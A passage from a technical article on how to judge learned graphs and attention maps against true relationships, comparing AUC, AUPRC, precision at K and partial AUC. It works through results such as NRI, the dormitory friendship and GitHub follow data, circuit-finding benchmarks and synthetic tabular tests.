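Accuracy can even rank an informative score below one that flags nothing. Suppose a score correctly flags half of the 710 links and wrongly flags 6.3% of the non-links. Its accuracy is 93.3%, almost six points lower than if it had flagged nothing. Flagging pairs raises accuracy only if more than half of the flagged pairs are real links, which is very hard to achieve when fewer than one pair in a hundred is a link.

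### What an AUC of 0.86 leaves open

AUC avoids this problem because it uses the two rates separately, each as a share of its own group. For the same reason it doesn't show how many of the flagged pairs are real. Precision depends on the edge density $\pi$ as well as the two rates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Calculating precision from an AUC requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. A common one is that the scores of edges and non-edges follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance $\sigma^2$ but different means. Because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, this assumption only needs to hold after some order-preserving rescaling.

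Under that assumption, subtract the score of a random non-edge from the score of a random edge. The difference is also normal, with a mean equal to the gap between the two means and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that the difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_{\text{edge}} - \mu_{\text{non-edge}}}{\sigma}$$

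Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the GitHub result, the steps are:

1. $\Phi^{-1}(0.86) = 1.080$, so $d = 1.080 \times 1.414 = 1.528$. The average link scores about one and a half standard deviations above the average non-link.
2. To find half the links, set the threshold at the links' mean score. This flags 355 of them.
3. The threshold is 1.528 standard deviations above the non-links' mean, and 6.33% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.
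4. 6.33% of 79,662 non-links is about 5,041 false alarms.
5. The precision is 355/(355 + 5,041), or 6.6%.

So about 14 of every 15 flagged pairs would be wrong. That is still seven times better than picking pairs at random, and the AUC of 0.86 is a correct description of the ranking. Most people who read "86%" would expect a better list, though. Other thresholds on the same curve give:

| Links found | True links flagged | False links flagged | Precision |
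|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 | 198 | 26% |
| 18% | 128 | 582 | 18% |
| 50% | 355 | 5,041 | 6.6% |
| 90% | 639 | 32,085 | 2.0% |

Precision depends heavily on the density of the graph. In the dormitory data, the AUC for close friends was slightly lower, at 0.84, but 83 people make only 6,806 ordered pairs, and the final graph has 708 associations. Under the same assumption, precision is about 42% when half the friendships are found, so the list of links would be far more reliable despite the lower AUC.

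These precisions are estimates that assume the scores follow bell curves, and the assumption matters a lot. For example, two scores could take only the values 1 and 0 on the GitHub links. Score A gives a 1 to 72% of the links and to nothing else, while score B gives a 1 to every link but also to 28% of the non-links. Both have an AUC of exactly 0.86, but all of the pairs that A flags are real links, compared with only 3% of the pairs that B flags. The model of Knyazev and colleagues samples discrete edge types, so bell curves may describe its scores poorly, and its real precision could be well above or below 6.6%. That precision has to be computed from the scores, because the AUC doesn't determine it.

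### Measures that focus on the top of the ranking

The simplest alternative is precision at K, the share of the K highest-scoring pairs that are edges. A common choice for K is the number of true edges, which makes precision and recall equal. *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) uses this rule for links held out of training. In the ten-pair example, K is 3 and the top three pairs contain two edges, so precision is 2/3. On the assumed GitHub curve, the top 710 pairs would contain about 128 links, a precision of 18%.

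The same paper reports a version for each node separately. It takes a node's ten highest-ranked candidate partners, counts how many are true, and divides by ten or by the node's number of held-out links, whichever is smaller. A node with only three held-out links can therefore still score 1. Scoring nodes separately is useful for attention, whose rows aren't directly comparable, because each node's candidates are ranked only against one another.

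Many gene-network studies instead report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, proved that precision, recall, F1, accuracy and three other threshold-based measures all rank methods identically once K is fixed, because the number of true edges among the top K determines all of them. They also found that the rankings change with K and that nothing in the data identifies the right value. They advise against such measures unless the application sets K, as when a shop shows each customer eight products.

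AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, avoids the choice by averaging over all thresholds. In the ten-pair example, recall reaches 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at precisions of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. Averaging the three precisions gives an AUPRC of 0.72. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.3, the edge density. On the assumed GitHub curve, the AUPRC is about 0.11, against a chance level of 0.009. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the edge density.

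In practice, programs also join the points in different ways. The average above treats the curve as a series of steps. Joining the same points with straight lines gives 0.69. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) ran ten popular tools on one set of cell-type predictions and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools gave exactly the same AUC. In a contest to predict which genes regulate which, one entry ranked 2nd of 29 with one tool and 25th with another.

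Ties cause the worst errors. The "no link" answer on GitHub ties every pair, so its precision-recall curve has only one real point, at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.009. Some tools always start the curve at a precision of 1 and draw a straight line to the next point. This gives a method that found no links an area of 0.50. Chen and colleagues recommend naming the tool and its version, and avoiding straight-line interpolation.

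Partial AUC keeps the ROC curve but uses only its left-hand end, where the threshold is high and few non-edges are flagged. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, stop at an FPR of 0.1. They rescale the area $A$ with a correction due to McClish, so that chance is still 0.5 and perfection is still 1:

$$\text{AUC}_{f} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - f^2/2}{f - f^2/2}\right)$$

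where $f$ is the largest FPR allowed. This easily separates the two scores that had the same full AUC: A gets 0.86 and B gets 0.57.

On a very sparse graph, however, an FPR of 0.1 already includes many false links. On GitHub it allows 7,966, eleven times the number of real links. ROC50, an older measure that Saito and Rehmsmeier describe, stops after 50 false positives regardless of the number of non-edges. That limit is closer to the number of links someone might check.

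### The dispute over AUC and AUPRC

Many researchers believe that AUC overstates a method's performance when true edges are rare and that AUPRC is the better choice. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) argues for this view using a test very similar to the one for attention. A graph neural network classifies nodes in a synthetic graph with planted five-node "houses". A separate program, GNNExplainer, scores every nearby edge by its importance to a prediction, and the reference labels mark the edges of the house.

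For nodes at the shoulder of the house, where the roof meets the walls, the average AUC was 0.98 but the average AUPRC was 0.51. Himmelhuber and colleagues attribute this gap to the many irrelevant edges, which keep the false positive rate low even when there are many false positives. Their recall results support this. A house has six edges, and the six top-scoring edges included only 51% of them on average, fewer than a reader would expect from an AUC of 0.98.

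Saito and Rehmsmeier had made the general argument six years earlier, with a small example. A classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten of each, it flags six positives and four negatives, so its precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, it flags three positives and six negatives, and its precision falls to 0.33. Both rates are unchanged, and accuracy is still 0.6. They called ROC plots "deceptive" in such cases because readers misinterpret the false positive rate, though that doesn't make the plots wrong.

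Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of fixed quality on 10,000 items and varied the share of positives from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100. The AUC stayed the same, while the AUPRC changed drastically. They argue that imbalance therefore can't inflate the AUC. They also tried subtracting the chance level from the AUPRC or dividing by it, but neither made results comparable across datasets, because the effect of the share of positives depends on the shape of each curve. They trace the popular belief that imbalance inflates the AUC to an aside in a well-cited paper by Davis and Goadrich, which offered an intuition but no demonstration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds "no grounds" to call AUC misleading, and attributes the lower values of AUPRC to the two metrics measuring different things.

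McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly what the difference is. For each true edge, let $t$ be its score, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of non-edges above it, and $F(t)$ the share of all pairs above it. Averaging over the true edges,

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

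In the ten-pair example, the shares of non-edges ranked above the three edges are 0, 1/7 and 2.5/7, counting the tie as half. Their average is 0.17, and subtracting it from 1 gives the AUC of 0.83 again. The only difference that depends on the model is the division by $F(t)$. $F(t)$ is tiny near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it heavily penalizes false positives there.

McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a non-edge with the edge directly below it raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more the higher the swap occurs. On GitHub, moving a link from second place to first raises the AUPRC by 0.5/710, or 0.0007. Moving the 400th link from place 10,001 to place 10,000 raises it by about 0.000000006. The first swap therefore raises the AUPRC roughly 125,000 times as much as the second, although each raises the AUC by one part in 56.6 million.

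Whether this property is good depends on how the scores will be used, and McDermott and colleagues argue that the rarity of positives isn't enough to decide this. If missing a case does serious harm, as in screening for a disease, the most important mistakes are positives with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the swap that improves AUPRC most will be within the group where positives are more common. In simulations with two groups, whose positive rates were 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar rates and clearer where the rates differed more. In a social network, the groups could be people with many links and people with few, and a high AUPRC might mostly reflect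 good scores for the people with many links.

Defenders of AUC are right that rare edges don't inflate it and that it is the better measure for comparing results on graphs of different density. But someone who reports an AUC of 0.98 and then draws only the six strongest links needs a measure that heavily penalizes false links among the highest-scoring pairs, as AUPRC and precision at K do. For attention maps, the critics' practical advice is therefore mostly sound, although their usual reason for it, that rarity inflates AUC, is wrong.

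| Measure | What it estimates | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often a random edge outscores a random non-edge | 0.5 |
| Partial AUC | The same, counting only the highest-scoring non-edges | 0.5 after rescaling |
| Precision at K | The share of the K strongest links that are real | Edge density |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | Edge density |
| Top-k score per node | How many of a node's true partners are among its own strongest links | Varies by node |

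Precision is only informative if the test set keeps the graph's real density. Because a full graph has so many pairs, link-prediction researchers often test on a sample with equal numbers of links and non-links. On the assumed GitHub curve, precision when half the links are found would be 89% on such a sample, 44% with ten non-links per link, and 6.6% on the full data. The AUC would be 0.86 in all three cases. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared AUC with AUPRC on test sets with ten negatives per positive and found that the two often ranked methods quite differently. For imbalanced test sets, it recommends AUPRC, or precision at K with K set to the number of true links.

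*Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* (2021) cites a then-unpublished study in which AUC and AUPRC disagreed about which of two methods was better in about a third of comparisons. Bi and colleagues later ran 25 methods on 340 real networks. AUPRC and two other measures that emphasise high ranks agreed closely with one another (average rank correlation 0.94) but only moderately with AUC. Bi and colleagues recommend reporting AUC together with one of those three measures.

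### When the choice of metric changes the verdict

In the case mentioned earlier, the kidney-cell runs of scGPT that Kendiukhov analysed, using more cells raised the AUC against TRRUST but weakened the match at the top of the ranking. The average AUC rose from 0.858 with 200 cells to 0.925 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 3,000. To measure the match at the top, Kendiukhov kept the 100 strongest targets of each gene and computed F1 for the resulting network. This F1 fell between 200 and 1,000 cells, then fell again between 1,000 and 3,000 in seven of the nine runs.

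Both can be true because the graph is so sparse. The runs covered 1,930 genes, which make about 3.7 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST lists only 51 of those pairs as links. One minus the AUC is the average share of non-links ranked above a true link. The average true link therefore had about 529,000 non-links above it at 200 cells and about 246,000 at 3,000 cells. This is a real improvement, but it occurred far below the top-ranked pairs that anyone would draw as a network.

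The F1 result needs just as much caution. If all 1,930 genes count as sources, keeping 100 targets for each produces a network of 193,000 links. Even if that network contained all 51 true links, its F1 would be only 0.0005. Kendiukhov reports values around 0.0001, which correspond to roughly ten true links, so the decline involves only a few links. The nine runs also share a tissue and a reference database, so they aren't independent confirmations.

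Another difference is that the F1 takes the top 100 within each gene's own list, while the AUC pools all genes. The AUC could therefore rise because the model gives higher scores overall to genes that regulate many others, even if it gets worse at picking out each one's targets. Kendiukhov recommends reporting both kinds of measure. Computing an AUC within each gene's list would also help separate the two explanations here.

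*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) shows that even two versions of AUC can disagree. The study treats the components of small transformers as nodes and the pathways between them as edges. The true edges form the circuit that carries out a model's task, which is known because the benchmark's creators trained each model to implement a particular program. The pair scores come from circuit-finding methods, not attention weights, but the scoring problem is the same. In the median case, the true circuit contains 5.7% of the edges.

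Tan and colleagues' own method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits and applies it to new ones. They compared it with several other methods on 16 new cases. PGExplainer trains a small network to choose edges that preserve the model's output. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks what happens, while EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect from gradients. In the main evaluation, they computed each ROC curve using circuits of ten fixed sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. EAP-IG had the highest median AUC, followed by PGExplainer (0.950) and GCL (0.946). A version of GCL that didn't pass information between edges reached 0.926.

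They then recomputed the AUC using every distinct score as a threshold. ACDC provides no such scores, so its curve used the 16 settings at which they had run it. The order changed, and the new order is closer to the one from precision, which they measured on circuits no larger than the true one:

| Method | Median AUC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
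| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| GCL without exchange | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |

Measuring a ROC curve at only a few fixed sizes can change its AUC, because straight lines replace the curve between those points. In the ten-pair example, using only the top 1, the top 4 and all 10 pairs would lower the AUC from 0.83 to 0.74. The ten sizes that Tan and colleagues used are especially coarse for the top-ranked edges. The median graph has 262 edges, so the two smallest sizes each contain less than one edge. At the three smallest sizes, all but one of the methods had a median precision of zero.

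Tan and colleagues still prefer the ten sizes, since all the methods then get the same test and ACDC's 16 settings give a rougher curve than the other methods have. Switching to all thresholds also led the selection procedure to choose a different GCL design, so the AUCs in the two GCL rows come from different networks than the precision and recall figures. The fall from 0.926 to 0.858 for the version without exchange therefore reflects a change of network as well as metric. Both precision figures can be compared directly because they come from the original design and its own control. Preventing the exchange lowered precision from 0.534 to 0.381, a much larger loss than the 0.02 difference in AUC.

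## Friendships and forces inferred from observed events

The model whose attention matched close friendships in the dormitory with an AUC of 0.84 combines two earlier models. Its method for inferring edges comes from Neural Relational Inference (NRI), which Kipf and colleagues built for moving objects. To follow events such as messages and calls, it uses part of DyRep, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2019. NRI is the better one to start with because the true edges in its simulations are known.

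### How Neural Relational Inference finds a graph

NRI's encoder starts by treating every pair of objects as possibly linked. It converts each object's trajectory into a vector and combines each pair's vectors into a description of that pair. Two objects may move alike only because springs attach both to a third, so the encoder then sums, for each object, the descriptions of all its pairs. It uses these sums to build a second description of each pair, which depends on the whole system. A softmax turns this second description into probabilities for the edge types.

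The decoder needs an actual graph, so the model draws one edge type for each pair. A hard draw would block training, because a small change in the encoder's scores usually leaves the drawn type the same and so gives no hint of how to improve them. Kipf and colleagues instead add random noise $g$ to the scores $h_{ij}$ and apply a softmax:

$$z_{ij} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{h_{ij} + g}{\tau}\right)$$

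When $\tau$ is small, $z_{ij}$ is close to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but it still changes smoothly with the scores. Training used $\tau = 0.5$, and testing used hard draws.

The decoder uses the small network for the sampled edge type to compute a message from one object to the other. It then adds up the messages that reach each object, converts the total into a change in position and velocity, and adds that change to the object's current state.

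Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for departing from a prior, which is a set of probabilities the researcher assigns to the edge types beforehand. For inferred probabilities $q_k$ and prior probabilities $p_k$, the penalty for one pair is $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$. A uniform prior penalises certainty about any type equally, while a sparse prior penalises certainty about an edge more than certainty that there is none. In the recordings of a person walking, Kipf and colleagues gave "no edge" a prior of 0.91 and each of the three other types 0.03. The penalty is then $-\ln 0.91 = 0.09$ for certainty that a pair has no edge and $-\ln 0.03 = 3.51$ for certainty about a particular type of edge. Inferring an edge therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the error term by more than the difference, about 3.4.

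### Springs, charges and oscillators

Besides springs and charged particles, Kipf and colleagues simulated oscillators, some pairs of which influence each other's timing. They measured the percentage of pairs that each method labelled correctly:

| Method | Springs, 5 / 10 objects | Charges, 5 / 10 objects | Oscillators, 5 / 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between paths | 52.4 / 50.4 | 55.8 / 51.4 | 62.8 / 59.3 |
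| NRI | 99.9 / 98.4 | 82.1 / 70.8 | 96.0 / 75.7 |
| Encoder trained on the true labels | 99.9 / 98.8 | 95.0 / 94.6 | 99.7 / 97.1 |

Accuracy is a fair measure here, unlike on the sparse GitHub graph, because the two labels are about equally common in all three simulations, so giving every pair the same label would score about 50%. The edge types have no names, so Kipf and colleagues matched them to labels in whichever way gave the higher accuracy. With two types, this guarantees a score of at least 50%, but over 10,000 test simulations it adds almost nothing to a chance-level score.

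Kipf and colleagues used the true labels to choose the correlation baseline's threshold, which gave it an advantage, but it still did little better than guessing on springs. NRI's success with springs is very clear, but its results for ten charges or ten oscillators are far below those of the same encoder trained on labels.

A balanced test is a poor measure of performance on sparse graphs, though. Kipf and colleagues also ran their trained spring model on particles with no springs, and it correctly labelled 98.4% of the pairs as unconnected, leaving 1.6% as false positives. At that rate, GitHub's 79,662 unlinked pairs would produce about 1,275 false links, almost twice the number of real ones.

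### Larger graphs and stronger baselines

Later researchers have mostly switched from accuracy to AUC. *GraIP* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer graphs from data, includes a rerun of NRI. With springs, the AUC was 1.00 for five objects and 0.998 for ten. With charges, it was 0.91 for five objects and 0.80 for ten.

The benchmark also replaced the learned decoder with the true simulator, which should make the task easier. For five charges, the prediction error fell to about a twelfth, but the AUC of the inferred graph fell to 0.58. Kipf and colleagues had seen a similar failure and traced it to the simulator, which caps the force between particles that come very close. Wherever the cap applies, changing the inferred edge does not affect the predicted motion, so the encoder gets no training signal. A model can therefore predict motion much better while inferring an almost random graph,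 if the rest of the model has the physics right.

*GraIP* reports an accuracy of 91.6% but an AUC of 0.73 for a version of NRI with a different sampling method, tested on ten objects and springs. These can't both describe the same scores. Every correctly flagged spring has a higher score than every correctly rejected pair, so on balanced labels an accuracy of 91.6% guarantees an AUC of at least 0.83. The paper attributes the low AUC to sensitivity to thresholds, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction.

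Larger graphs are a more serious problem for NRI. *Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods for Interacting Dynamical Systems with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on graphs that imitate eleven kinds of real network. As the number of objects rose from 15 to 100, NRI's average AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 on springs and from 0.72 to 0.64 on charges.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a simplified form of brain activity, in which each node has only one number at each time step. NRI's AUC there was 0.66 with 15 nodes and 0.57 with 100. A method based on partial correlation, which measures how two nodes vary together after allowing for the others, stayed at 0.93. On the graphs that imitate social networks, NRI scored 0.52 and partial correlation scored 0.94. They didn't run partial correlation on the springs, because the method accepts only one number per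 node, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it would also beat NRI there.

In a more recent comparison on springs, mutual information, a simple and general measure of statistical dependence, had higher AUCs than NRI. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, tested ten objects on two kinds of random graph. Mutual information had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.94, while NRI had 0.80 and 0.86. On the first kind of graph, however, NRI had the higher AUPRC, at 0.61 compared with 0.57 for mutual information.

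Sun and colleagues attribute NRI's low scores to the fact that it infers a new graph for every trajectory, whereas all the trajectories in their test share one graph. The shared graph probably also explains why a simple measure did much better here than correlation did in the original tests, since evidence about each pair accumulates over many trajectories. A log of messages within one group of people is closer to the shared-graph case, because friendships change slowly and every message adds evidence about the same graph. Simple counts are therefore serious competitors for a model of social events.

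The same comparison includes another case of good prediction with a bad graph. On a simulation of gene regulation with 100 nodes, the forecasting model MTGNN had the lowest root-mean-square error of all the methods, but its learned graph had an AUC of 0.50.

*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) points out that methods in this family also generally assume the data cover every interacting agent. This is true for springs in a box but not for residents of a dormitory, who have friends elsewhere.

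### From trajectories to messages

Knyazev and colleagues wanted to infer relationships from events rather than movement. They started from DyRep, a model that distinguishes brief communications, such as messages, from associations, which are lasting changes to the graph, such as one person naming another as a close friend. The model keeps a list of numbers for each person, called an embedding, and updates it as events arrive.

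In their version, the latent dynamic graph model, a message from Ana to Ben sets off these steps:

1. The model updates Ben's embedding using $z_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_S h_u + W_R z_v^{\text{old}} + W_T \Delta\tau)$. The term $h_u$ summarises the embeddings of Ana's neighbours, weighted by Ana's attention to each. The other two terms are Ben's old embedding and the time since Ben's last event. The matrices $W$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Ana's embedding changes in the same way, using Ben's neighbours.
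2. An NRI encoder takes in everyone's embeddings, makes its two passes over the graph, and infers probabilities for the edge types between Ana and Ben. The model draws a type, and this becomes the new attention between them.
3. When Ana next contacts Cleo, the new attention determines how much of Ben's embedding feeds into Cleo's update.

DyRep has the same first step but needs the graph as an input. It updates attention with a fixed rule that has no learned parameters. A message between two people changes their attention only if the supplied graph already links them, and only direct neighbours count. Testing DyRep's attention against that graph would therefore be circular, as with graph attention. The latent dynamic graph model avoids this problem because it doesn't receive the graph.

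Both models predict events by computing a rate for each pair from the two embeddings. Training raises the rate for pairs that interact and lowers it for a sample of pairs that don't. DyRep joins the two embeddings end to end. Knyazev and colleagues multiplied them through a learned matrix, so that a feature of one person can combine with a feature of the other. This improved both models' predictions, and the prediction figures below are for this version.

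One version of the model had a uniform prior over two edge types. The other had a sparse prior of 0.90 for "no edge" and 0.05 for each of two edge types. The sparse prior penalizes certainty about an edge by 2.9 more than certainty about its absence.

### Five relationships and one follow graph

The dormitory data contain 43,469 communications for training, dated September 2008 to April 2009. The GitHub data contain 10,604, including actions such as starring another user's project or commenting on a reported problem. The full GitHub data were too sparse, so Knyazev and colleagues kept only users who had started at least 200 communications and 7 associations during 2013. The GitHub results therefore describe very active users.

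After the last training event, they compared the attention table with each set of labels, once as the labels stood at the start of training and once as they stood at the end:

| Relationship | Start, uniform prior | Start, sparse prior | End, uniform prior | End, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Socialise twice a week | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
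| Discuss politics | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Linked through blogs or Twitter | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Tagged in Facebook photos | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GitHub follows | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sparse prior gave the higher AUC in all twelve comparisons, and the labels from the end of training always matched better than those from the start. Knyazev and colleagues argue that a model allowed only a few edges has to select strong ones, and they point out that real relationships are also sparse.

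The familiar figures of 0.84 and 0.86 come from the table's most favourable column. For labels from the start of training, the figure for close friendship is only 0.03 higher than the figure for socialising. The table has no confidence intervals, and the 6,806 ordered pairs in the dormitory come from only 83 people, so they are far from independent. The description of the test doesn't specify which of the two edge types supplied the scores.

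### Where the match could come from

Knyazev and colleagues call the match with close friendship interesting because "we only observe how nodes communicate". However, they also trained on the association events, which in the dormitory log are 365 records of close friendship. Close friendship had the highest AUC of any relationship, and its AUC also rose the most from the start to the end of training, by 0.15 with the sparse prior.

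The overlap is much larger on GitHub. The number of follow links grew from 149 to 710, so at least 561 of the final links, or 79%, appeared during the period the data cover. Of the 1,455 association events, 1,040 are in the training part. Each one triggers an update for the two users involved, just as a communication does, so the labels from the end of training partly reflect events the model received as input.

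The labels from the start are a cleaner test, and they give AUCs of 0.69 for close friends and 0.80 for follows. These values may understate the real agreement, because a friendship that ended in October should not show up in attention from April. Training a model on communications alone would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

A second possible source is simple contact. As Knyazev and colleagues describe the encoder, an event changes the attention of only the two people involved. The attention table starts random, so a pair with no events would keep its random value. This could affect many pairs in the dormitory data, because communications among three or four people make up over 90% of all events. If that share also holds for the training data, fewer than 4,350 communications remain for about 3,400 other pairs, or roughly 1.3 each.

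Suppose an analyst threw the attention away and gave each pair a 1 if it had any event and a 0 otherwise. The AUC of a score with only two values is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

This reaches an AUC of 0.84 if, for example, 80% of friends and 12% of other pairs had an event. The paper doesn't give the real percentages, which may be quite different. It also doesn't give an AUC for message counts or for an untrained encoder that has processed the same events. Without these figures, nobody can tell how much of the 0.84 comes from learning.

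### Learned graphs against random ones

The paper does include one very useful control for prediction. Knyazev and colleagues trained the same model with a random graph that stayed fixed, so that attention carried no information about the people. For each test event, they ranked everyone by the predicted rate and recorded the rank of the actual partner. Lower ranks are better:

| Attention | Dormitory: mean rank | Dormitory: AUC, close friends | GitHub: mean rank | GitHub: AUC, follows |
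|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform prior | 16.0 | – | 68.7 | – |
| Learned, uniform prior | 16.9 | 0.76 | 66.6 | 0.85 |
| Random, sparse prior | 17.1 | – | 71.6 | – |
| Learned, sparse prior | 12.7 | 0.84 | 67.3 | 0.86 |
| DyRep with the reference graph | 11.0 | – | 73.8 | – |

On GitHub, learning the attention improved the mean rank from 71.6 to 67.3 with the sparse prior. This 4.3-place gain is probably real, since its standard error, estimated from the spread over ten runs, is about 1.7. But it is small compared with the total improvement over random guessing, which gives a mean rank of around 140. The model with a random graph already achieves 94% of that improvement. With the uniform prior, the gain is 2.1 places with a standard error of about 1.5, which could easily be chance.

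The dormitory results depend on the prior. With the sparse prior, learned attention improved the mean rank from 17.1 to 12.7, far more than the variation between runs. This improvement is the best evidence in the paper that the inferred edges are useful to the model. With the uniform prior, learned attention was no better than a random graph, although its AUC against close friendship was 0.76.

The reference graph was not always useful. On GitHub, DyRep with the real follow links had a mean rank of 73.8, slightly worse than the latent dynamic graph model with random graphs. An attention table that matched the follow graph perfectly might therefore have done little for the latent dynamic graph model's predictions. The follow links do help in a different design, since a simple graph neural network that used them reached 53.8.

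Knyazev and colleagues also tried rules that involve no learning. On GitHub, ranking partners by how often they had communicated with the user in the training data gave a mean rank of 58, better than the 67.3 from learned attention. Averaging this frequency with the model's predictions gave the best result, 43.0. In the dormitory, picking at random from the people with whom a resident socialised twice a week gave a mean rank of 11, the same as the best trained model's.

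Knyazev and colleagues advise caution with the frequency rule because it can't adapt when people change their habits. This is a fair objection to using the rule for prediction, but it matters less for the agreement test, which only compares a table computed from past events with a table of relationships. Past counts predict GitHub communications better than the attention model does, so they may match the follow links at least as well as attention does.

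### Friendship from phone records alone

In a separate study of phones and surveys, Eagle and colleagues accurately inferred 95% of friendships from the observed phone data alone, without using learned attention. Friends differed from other pairs in their calling patterns and in when and where they were near each other.

This figure shows that the records themselves can contain a strong signal of friendship, but it can't be compared directly with 0.84. It isn't an AUC, which would also depend on how the method scored pairs who were not friends, and the participants weren't the same 83 residents. The dormitory result still lacks a baseline AUC for the same pairs and labels, with scores computed directly from calls, messages and encounters.

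Such a baseline needs care because being near someone is weak evidence of friendship. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, followed 134 students whose phones scanned for nearby Bluetooth devices every five minutes. Over 119 days, the average student came within range of about 104 of the others. In data like these, a score that records only whether two people were ever in range would barely separate friends from classmates who use the same dining hall.

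Sekara and Lehmann found that pairs with a weak signal, who were probably further apart, were less likely to be near each other again in the next few scans and less likely to be friends on Facebook. Knyazev and colleagues had already removed doubtful encounters from the dormitory data, using the probabilities that came with the dataset. A good baseline could therefore count the remaining events for each pair and treat an evening call differently from a shared lecture.

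## Synthetic data with a planted answer

The dormitory test had two weaknesses that more data would not fix. The surveys only approximated real friendship, and some of the friendship records were also in the training data. Synthetic data avoids both problems. Experimenters create a graph, generate data from it and train a network on that data alone, so every label is correct and none is used in training. They can also run a second method on the same data to check that the graph can be recovered from it, which is not possible with a friendship survey.

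However, synthetic data are simpler than real-world data. The planted graph describes how the data were generated, but a network may have solved its task in some other way.

### Ten columns and a hidden graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues reviewed nine networks for tabular data in which researchers had presented the learned weights as relationships between columns. For eight, the only evidence was a picture of the weights, which the developers often defended by noting that the linked columns had related meanings. Two had used synthetic data, but its input columns were independent of one another, so there was no wider graph to find.

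Dubbeldam and colleagues therefore made six datasets of ten columns each. For the three linear datasets, they linked each pair of columns with probability 0.267, or about 12 of the 45 pairs. They then drew a random covariance matrix that fitted the graph and sampled rows from a normal distribution with that covariance. For the three nonlinear datasets, they filled three hidden variables with random numbers and passed these through three layers of columns. Each column was a smooth function of its parents, such as $(x_1x_2 + x_3^2)/3$, plus noise.

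They tested four networks. FT-Transformer is a fairly plain transformer with one position per column, and T2G-Former is a transformer adapted to learn a graph of columns. INCE and FiGNN are graph neural networks that start with every column linked to every other. For comparison, they ran BDgraph, a statistical method that estimates which columns remain dependent once the others are known. These are the average AUCs with 4,000 training rows:

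| Dataset | FT-Transformer | T2G-Former | INCE | FiGNN | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Linear 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Linear 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

BDgraph's results show that the linear data contain nearly all the information needed to recover the graph, so a lack of information does not explain the networks' failure there. Dubbeldam and colleagues also repeated the test on two of the datasets with up to 100,000 rows, without tuning the networks, and the AUCs stayed about the same. The nonlinear data are a weaker check, because BDgraph can only model linear relationships and its AUCs there are mediocre.

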